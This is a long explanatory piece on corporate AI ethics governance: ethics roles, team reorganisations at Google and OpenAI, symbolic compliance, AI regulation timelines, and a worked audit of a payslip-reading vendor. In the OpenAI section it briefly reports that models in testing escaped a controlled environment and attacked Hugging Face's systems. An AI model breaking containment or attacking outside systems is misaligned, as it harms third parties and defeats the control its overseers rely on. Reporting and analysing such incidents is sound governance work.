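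A small company may still have an advantage because the person who notices a problem might sit next to the founder and can raise it the same afternoon with someone who has the power to stop a launch. The three start-ups that Ruster and Davis studied could revise their principles and practices together, which would be slower in a company with thousands of staff. This advantage disappears if the founder has promised investors a launch date and nobody else can overrule the founder. A start-up that can't afford a specialist could at least make one person responsible for ethical concerns and decide before testing what result would delay the launch.

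### Ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs

Some large companies appoint people to handle ethical questions across the business. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed people with such jobs in Silicon Valley and called them "ethics owners". The study's main finding is that companies fit ethics into the beliefs they already hold. A company that believes in meritocracy trusts its talented engineers to work out the right answer. One that expects technology to solve most problems looks for a tool or procedure, and one that defers to the market does only as much as the market will reward. An ethics owner may therefore have a title and a budget but little room to question the business itself.

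The instructions that come with a role also matter. According to Deng and colleagues, the same study describes practitioners whose employers had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and not to look for harmful bias. If the vendor gave an ethics owner these instructions, that person would probably deal with the payslip error only once a newspaper was about to report it.

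Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) examined how such people try to change a company from within. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to establish new practices, much as someone starting a business has to find customers and allies. The workers faced three obstacles:

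- Their companies organised work around product launches, so ethics competed with the launch date.
- Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from colleagues and knowledge they relied on.

People took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. An ethics specialist with no formal authority depends on knowing which engineer will answer a message and which manager will listen. A reorganisation can destroy these relationships even if nobody loses a job.

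### From volunteers to permanent structures

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents and sorted what they heard into prevalent, emerging and aspirational practices.

In the prevalent situation, companies acted when the press or a regulator pressured them. Nobody was clearly accountable, and volunteers did much of the work. In the emerging situation, companies looked for problems earlier and added some support for responsible AI around their existing structures. Practitioners hoped for an organisation that anticipates harm, makes responsible AI part of every team's normal process, and rewards people for it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* summarises the main obstacles in the study as weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard project selection.

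Companies seem to have moved some way towards the emerging stage since then. In early studies, developers discovered bias by chance or discussed it in "water cooler conversations". Research since 2023 describes specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, along with steering committees with members from several departments. Deng and colleagues call this change incomplete, and the studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that the teams building models have far more staff.

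### Procedures that leave the product unchanged

A permanent role or procedure may still have little influence on products. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. The interviewees included engineers, researchers and product managers. Many had established something lasting, such as an ethics step in the release process, standard documents or a reusable tool, but these often failed to change what the company built.

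The main reason was that ethics staff had no authority over the product. They depended on the support of senior leaders, found it hard to convince colleagues of harms that had not happened yet, and often disagreed with product teams about features or deadlines. There were no standard rules for when product teams had to involve them, so they relied on informal relationships.

They did better when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. At the vendor, misread payslips are a defect, so an ethics specialist could probably get them fixed. The same specialist would have much more trouble with the question of whether a bank should judge people by their payslips, because making the software more accurate would not settle it.

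The history of privacy work suggests that a senior title is not enough either. Many companies now have a chief privacy officer, internal audits and dedicated engineers. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, whom the study cites, argues that companies limit these employees' contact with product design so much that their work ends up serving corporate surveillance. That is one critic's interpretation, but AI ethics teams could face the same danger if their procedures grow faster than their authority.

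### Values in five British companies

Formal authority can't cover every decision. Reviewers don't see most of the small choices an analyst makes when cleaning data, so these depend on what the analyst thinks colleagues expect. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) studied this influence in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*. Between June 2021 and March 2022, they interviewed 30 employees of five digital technology businesses in the UK: a multinational internet provider, two large software companies, a digital services provider and a small recruitment start-up.

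The values a company espouses, for example on its website, can differ from those it enacts in its decisions. Employees said company values influenced conduct when people could point to good examples of them, when the stated values matched what the company already did, and when people sincerely believed in them. One participant said, "You can't have a value if you don't believe in it fully."

This finding is more hopeful than those of the American studies, but the study was also more likely to produce a hopeful result. The researchers recruited companies through human resources staff and senior directors, who had little reason to volunteer a company with a poor culture. They asked about character and ethical leadership, and became interested in company values only while analysing the answers. They relied on employees' accounts and did not compare them with what the companies built. Ethics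 specialists would be well placed to notice when a company sets a value aside to meet a deadline, whereas the British sample covered employees of many kinds. Both accounts can be true of the same company. Its staff may treat customers honestly every day because they share a value, while nobody has the authority to stop a harmful product.

### Central teams, embedded specialists and review boards

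An organisation that funds this work has to decide where to put the people who do it. It can set up a central team that serves the whole company, embed specialists in product teams, or have a review board that meets to judge projects others submit.

| Form | What it can see | What it can stop | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Patterns across products, and risks that belong to no single team | A launch, if every project must pass its review | Product teams avoid it or tell it little |
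| Embedded specialists | Early choices, while they are still cheap to change | Small decisions within the team, mostly by persuasion | They answer to the manager whose deadline they threaten |
| Review board | Whatever the team submits, often late | A launch, if its decisions are binding | It judges a polished account of a finished product |

At the bank, a specialist embedded in the loan team could hear the first discussion about using missed payments as the target and suggest something else. A central team might notice that the mortgage and credit card models use the same flawed target. A board would probably first see the target as one line in a long form, after months of work on the model. But the board might be the only one of the three that could block the model's launch.

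The comparison is based more on how these roles work and on individual cases than on measured results, but it gives some support to combining the two roles, with a specialist inside the team to notice problems and a board outside it to stop them. The specialist would need a manager outside the product team, or at least a performance review that doesn't depend on the launch. The board must also have real power, unlike OpenAI's safety advisory group, which the company's leaders can bypass.

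### Google's reorganisations

Google has moved its responsibility staff several times, which shows how hard it is to give them both a good view of the work and independence. Until January 2024, its main internal reviewer for AI ethics was Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30 people. The team belonged to the compliance office within global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news report from that month, the team had stopped some releases, but most product teams did not have to submit their work to it. After its leader left the role, Google kept about 10% of the staff in place and moved the rest to trust and safety, another part of global affairs. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title.

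In April 2024 the company moved other responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled."

In August 2026, Google was reported to be moving in the other direction. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the company was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, in a reorganisation planned for early September. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email,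 adds that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence. They also feared they would see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main model, were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them influence safety across all its models and products. This is a legitimate reason, since trust and safety was already in global affairs in 2024 and the move could make it easier to connect a problem found in testing with complaints from users. But it gives up some of the closeness to developers that the company had considered important two years earlier.

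The staff's worry about independence is harder to judge. Global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, which could make an alarming test result unwelcome there. But DeepMind also has an interest in releasing the models it builds, so the team was not independent before the move either. The team's influence will depend on whether it still gets access to models early enough to test them properly and whether a bad result can delay a release, neither of which an organisation chart shows.

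### OpenAI's departures and the preparedness team

OpenAI has spread some of its safety and ethics work across the company. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the members moved to other roles and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August.

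Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July without a public announcement, less than a year after joining from Meta. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams consider ethics while building models. Bakalar declined to comment but had argued at a recent conference that ethics is everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre.

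They are right that one ethicist could not examine everything a company of that size builds. But the practitioners Widder and Nafus interviewed also thought somebody should deal with harm, and usually expected it to be somebody else. Shared responsibility is more convincing when a company can name the people who do each part of the work. According to reports of its statement, OpenAI mentioned teams but did not say who had taken over Bakalar's work, which included how people interact with AI and the debate about machine consciousness.

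The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team concerns a different kind of work, which is assessing whether models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), adding that the leaders for each area all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, so the disagreement is about whether they still form a team.

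There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. TNW notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that specialists working beside the engineers may understand a model better. But some risks span several subjects, and a specialist inside a team that wants to ship a product may find it harder to object. A single head of safety could reduce both problems if she has time to examine the combined risk and the authority to stop a release.

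The reported reorganisation attracted suspicion because it came shortly after a serious incident. During testing, OpenAI's models had escaped from a controlled environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a level the company calls critical. Someone at OpenAI could therefore still slow a model down, though the company did not say who decided this. These events do not establish that the reorganisation caused, or would have prevented, any particular failure.

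### Decisions to delay

OpenAI also paused some aspects of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and announced new security measures, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Such a pause uses the most expensive of the six conditions, but it came after harm to another company, so it was what Rakova and colleagues call reactive.

The interviewees hoped for companies that act before harm occurs. Such a company might delay training its next model by several weeks to fix weaknesses in its security that nobody has exploited yet.

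If only one company delayed, its rivals could carry on, and dangerous capabilities might arrive almost as soon, leaving governments and society little extra time to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile for the company's own safety if it closed a security hole before a more powerful model existed.

It also matters who can order a delay. If only the chief executive can, a safety specialist who sees a danger still has to persuade the chief executive to act. A company that wanted to give its staff this power could set the conditions for a delay in advance and require any executive who overrules the staff to explain why in writing.

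### Arguments that win support

Practitioners without the power to delay have to persuade the people who control the budget. Deng and colleagues found four main arguments in the studies they reviewed, and each works better for some problems than for others.

The easiest argument to accept is that responsible AI work will take less effort than managers fear. A test that runs automatically whenever engineers change the model needs little extra time, and staff can add ethical questions to an existing privacy review. But this argument gives no one a reason to value the work, so it is unlikely to succeed when a problem needs an expensive solution. Staff may also give ethical questions little thought if the tools they use require little effort.

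Another argument is that responsible AI protects the company's reputation and long-term profits by keeping customers' trust and avoiding legal costs. Many practitioners said this was one of their main ways to convince leaders. Zimmer and colleagues (2022) go further, urging companies to make the long-term financial value of responsible AI a central part of their strategy. But a harm damages a company's reputation only if people find out about it and care, and applicants whom the bank refuses because of a misread payslip may never learn why.

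Work that customers ask for brings a quicker return. In two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, work on explainability won support once customers asked for more transparent systems. But the people who pay are often not the people at risk. The vendor's customer is the bank, which might want explanations that satisfy its own auditors and not care whether rejected applicants can understand them. Customers can also make decisions that go against the people at risk, as did the client who refused to give high-crime areas priority for street lighting.

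Regulation may be the most dependable argument, because a legal duty applies even when customers are indifferent. Practitioners cite both existing and expected laws, and this works best in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have influence. The argument applies only to what the law covers, and it can lead managers to ask for the least work that will satisfy an inspector.

### The objection to the business case

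Critics object that a company that supports ethics because it is profitable will support only the ethical work that makes or saves it money. Suppose that correcting the payslip error would cost the vendor £30,000, and that the bank would cancel a £500,000 contract if it discovered the error. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is £50,000, so the correction is worth the money. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is only £10,000, so the vendor would do better financially to leave the error alone, even though the applicants would lose just as much.

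The review contains some evidence that companies do reason this way. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited their business incentives. Metcalf and colleagues, as well as Mittal and colleagues (2024), describe organisations that took up fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. Practitioners in many other studies said that arguments about profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

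Despite this strong objection, practitioners may still need business arguments. Without them, a specialist may get no staff or time. Someone hired to reduce legal risk may also find problems the law doesn't cover. Regulation can change the calculation. If the vendor faced a £1 million fine for the error, even a 4% chance of discovery would make the correction worthwhile.

The danger is greatest when a harm counts only if there is a business case for fixing it. The vendor could reduce this danger by agreeing on a maximum error rate for each group of workers before anyone calculates the cost of meeting it. Managers could then compare the costs of different ways to reach that rate, such as correcting the software or paying people to check the difficult payslips. Abandoning the limit would require a separate, recorded decision, which someone other than the person responsible for sales should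 make.

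## Judging from outside whether the practice is real

A vendor can send the bank much the same documents whether it enforces a maximum error rate or only writes one into its policy. Regulators and auditors face this problem too, because they usually see a company's policies, committees and reports long before they see a decision that any of these changed.

### Ethics washing

Critics call the worst cases ethics washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. One example it gives is a complaint by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In 2019, he complained that the group's guidelines had softened these into "critical concerns". The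 criticism extends to universities, since many scholars of technology policy receive money from companies such as Google and Microsoft and often don't disclose it.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarises the wider literature in similar terms. According to that literature, values pages protect a company's reputation, while product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what it does. Companies also tend to prefer words like "safety" and "trust" to language about justice, which could be more disruptive inside the company.

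The accusation is hard to prove because it concerns motive. A company that means what it says but gives its staff no time can produce the same empty paperwork as a company that wants to mislead. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that their fairness evaluations had become performative and blamed a lack of time and money. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti also warns against "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral reasoning itself because companies misuse it.

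Public promises can also help even when a company made them for show. Staff can quote them to managers, as Wong's designers did, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on research suggesting that determined insiders can turn a symbolic change into a real one. It adds that a company's own ethics staff are a critical first line of protection in the absence of firm regulation or established outside audits.

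These replies are good reasons not to treat every set of principles as a deception, but principles still aren't evidence of good practice. An outsider can learn more by asking which decisions changed because of the principles than by asking about motive.

### How procedures come to count as compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, roles and documents that satisfy a rule without changing decisions or outcomes. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how it developed among American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964:

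1. The law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which personnel specialists promoted as protection against lawsuits.
3. Other employers copied these until they looked like ordinary good practice.
4. When workers sued, courts increasingly accepted the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked.
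5. Employers could then reduce their legal risk by maintaining the procedures, whether or not they treated anyone differently.

Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the courts' idea of compliance came partly from the organisations they were judging. Some of the procedures may have helped, since a complaints office can settle real complaints. But a court can't tell whether the office works by checking only that it exists.

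Ari Waldman found the same pattern in privacy. According to the summary in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, companies produce extensive documentation and focus on procedures instead of required results, which leaves people's privacy weakly protected. The comparison is close because AI governance relies on many similar documents.

Managers may sincerely believe a procedure works when it changes nothing. *Minimum Viable Ethics* cites organisational research on "decoupling", in which an organisation adds a structure to satisfy outsiders but keeps working as before. If departments are isolated and nobody tracks outcomes, even insiders may assume the structure works. An auditor therefore needs more than a confident answer from the head of responsible AI.

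### How far this has happened in AI

Deng and colleagues say only that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. Their caution is appropriate because the evidence covers only part of Edelman's account.

The early steps have reasonable support. Companies have created committees, roles and review procedures, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* found through interviews that many of these had little effect on products. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies described documentation as a compliance task. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that growing regulatory pressure expands visible governance without a matching increase in operational control. To test this hypothesis, researchers would have to compare companies under different degrees of pressure and measure who could actually stop or change a system.

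None of this evidence concerns courts. To establish the later steps, researchers would need cases in which a judge or regulator excused a harmful AI system because the company had followed a procedure. The main European duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so such cases have had little chance to arise under them.

Under European law, companies that follow certain official technical standards, called harmonised standards, are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This helps small companies that can't afford to argue about what "appropriate" data means. But if the standards mostly describe procedures and aren't specific about outcomes, an authority may accept the procedures as proof without looking at the results.

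### What the rules reach

The main laws and standards affect different people and different parts of the work.

| Rule | Who it concerns | Daily work it reaches | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of systems for purposes such as credit scoring, and suppliers of AI in some regulated products | Data, risk management, logging, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after launch | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
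| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply these models | Documenting models and informing the companies that build on them | Since 2 August 2025, with older models due to comply by 2 August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Assessing catastrophic risks and deciding on release | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as SB 53, with reports to a new state office | 1 January 2027 |
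| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same, plus keeping evidence for an outside auditor | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Organising how teams identify, measure and manage risks | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants a certificate | Company-wide policies, roles and procedures | Voluntary |

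The bank's loan model falls under the first row. The high-risk rules for systems like it were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months. The stated reason was that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The postponement also affects the impact assessment the bank will have to make.

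A high-risk system already in use before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to launch before the new date and to describe later changes as minor, so an outsider should ask for the list of changes as well as the launch date.

The same regulation weakened a duty that applied to nearly every team. Companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Another amendment lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, which makes fairness testing easier.

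Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act's bans on certain practices began to apply in February 2025 and most of its remaining rules in August 2026. The 2026 regulation added a ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. This ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers general image tools that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, so it affects what engineers build as well as what they document.

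### State laws for frontier developers

SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks, implement them and comply with them. Each framework must describe how the company reviews its safety measures when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

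A law like this works best if the promises are specific, and many are not. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an outsider can hardly show that it broke the promise. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may even encourage vague promises, because a company's failures are easier to prove if it has set a precise limit.

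They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. California's 30-day rule should make this easier to notice. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could make vague duties more precise. The final version cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2%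 of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois will require developers above the same revenue threshold to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The legislature's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

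An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a review it claims to have done. But the company will choose and pay the auditor, and Deng and colleagues doubt that evaluators commissioned by a company are truly independent. A company may also pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework.

### Voluntary frameworks and certificates

The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides risk work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing, and its accompanying playbook suggests ways to do each. Studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found practitioners adapting the framework to their organisations' procedures. A customer therefore learns very little when a company says it follows the framework, because the company may have adopted any part of it to any depth.

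Companies can be certified against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. A certificate is better evidence than a company's own claim, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) explain in *Engaged AI Governance* that it confirms an organisation has processes for governing AI, while the AI Act sets requirements for each system. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so certification doesn't establish that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

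Researchers who studied a start-up that held the certificate wrote that certification had not automatically made the development team aware of the legal requirements for a product.

### Regulation as support and as paperwork

The start-up makes training and support software for industry. It has about ten people in development and related roles, and none of its products are high-risk under the Act. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes reviewing 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the Act. They noted what they already did, proposed actions and charted each by impact and effort.

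The engineers welcomed some of the Act's requirements. They already wanted a log to trace errors, because customers' descriptions were often incomplete, and the same tool could meet the Act's logging rule. Other requirements needed little new work. For instance, the product already made clear when people were dealing with AI, so the team only had to check and document this.

The team put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit", the area for low impact and high effort. Developers rated the documentation's benefit beyond compliance as "negligible". They already looked for risks while testing and reviewing code, and thought a formal process would serve auditors more than developers. Data governance was confusing because the company used other firms' models and did not train its own.

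This is a problem for regulators. They can't inspect informal habits, so the requirements that developers found least useful are among those regulators most need. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining how a requirement improves the product or protects its users. That may help with some documents, but others exist mainly so that someone can check the company, and it would be more honest to tell staff that.

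The workshop seemed to soften attitudes. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. This was only one session at one small company. Jarvers was both the lead researcher and the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite in their answers. An outside facilitator took separate notes, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

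The start-up also shows that a rule can change what a company does before it applies, even if it may never apply. Its leaders chose to prepare for possible future duties, and the workshop led to a 12-month plan with tasks in the team's ordinary project software. Deng and colleagues report that many studies found the same effect, with companies writing policies, creating roles and setting aside resources because they expected regulation.

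Expecting regulation can also encourage companies to wait. The Act provides for a simplified documentation template for small companies, but it was still unavailable 18 months after enactment, so the start-up did not know whether to write full documentation or wait for the template. With the postponement to December 2027, a team may use the extra time to build better tests, or a manager may conclude that the deadline will move again. It is too early to tell which will be more common.

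### A check of the payslip vendor

Suppose the bank must decide whether to renew its contract and sends two people to visit the vendor for two days. The vendor's policy promises software that "works equally well for all workers". The vendor also says it found the payslip error, delayed a release and fixed the problem.

The visitors should give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. A changed design is better evidence than a policy, which anyone can write in an afternoon, because it leaves traces in code, test results and bills. Records that engineers keep for their own use, such as error logs, are more trustworthy than documents written for visitors, because the engineers would suffer if the records were wrong.

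| What the vendor shows | What it establishes | What it could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | The vendor has made a promise | Nobody may have used it in a decision |
| A completed impact assessment | Somebody considered the listed risks | The team may have written it after the decisions |
| A committee | People meet to review projects | It may never refuse or change anything |
| A changed design | The product is different | The change may be trivial or may have created another problem |
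| A delayed launch | Something mattered more than the date | The reason may have been commercial or technical |
| A recorded trade-off | Somebody weighed the options and took responsibility | The people affected may have had no say, or the reasons may be an afterthought |
| A concern followed to its outcome | At least one concern reached someone who could act | The vendor may have chosen its best case |

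The visitors first compare dates. The team finished the impact assessment three days after the original launch. It lists lower accuracy on some payslips as a medium risk, with "monitoring" as the remedy, but nobody has been assigned to do it. The committee approved all 11 projects it saw last year. That may mean it is weak, or that teams fix problems before they submit, so the visitors compare the submitted and approved versions. Two projects changed between submission and approval, and the visitors can trace one of those changes through to the software.

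They then look at the numbers. The vendor's original test report says that the software read 97% of 2,000 payslips correctly. The visitors ask for the results by format:

| Payslip format | Tested | Read correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,800 | 1,782 | 99% |
| Common among part-time workers | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |

The average was accurate, but the error rate for part-time workers was 21%. After correcting the software, the vendor measured 4% on this format, within its own limit of 5%. The bank tests the new version on 200 payslips from its own part-time applicants and finds 12 errors, or 6%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. The improvement is therefore real, but the bank needs a larger test to know whether the vendor meets its limit.

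The delay is less impressive than the vendor made it sound. The release log shows that the release was three weeks late, but for two of those weeks the team was also waiting for a security fix, so the payslip error may have delayed it by only one week.

The evidence for the recorded trade-off is stronger. Before the release, the head of product agreed to pay people to read unclear payslips, and noted that this would improve accuracy but expose applicants' private details to more strangers. The document's history confirms the date, and invoices confirm that the checking took place, but nobody asked applicants what they thought.

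Finally, the visitors ask for every concern that staff recorded in the past year, because the payslip case may be exceptional. There are 40, and the visitors pick ten at random. If the vendor had ignored half of the 40, the chance of picking none of the ignored ones would be about 1 in 4,600. If it had ignored only eight, the chance would be about 8%, so ten cases are enough to detect a widespread problem but might miss a smaller one. Seven of the ten have a decision and a reply to the person who raised the concern, and the other three have neither.

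A random sample can't include concerns that people never wrote down. The visitors could speak to engineers without managers present, and to someone who has left the company, but frightened employees may still say little to a customer.

On this evidence, the vendor can correct an error once somebody has measured it, but its formal reviews contribute little. The bank could renew the contract on condition that the vendor reports quarterly error rates for each format and answers the three neglected concerns. A regulator could require similar records if the law gave it that power.

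The bank also has a stake in what it is judging, because it wants fast, cheap loan decisions. The applicants who suffer from the errors have no part in the check.
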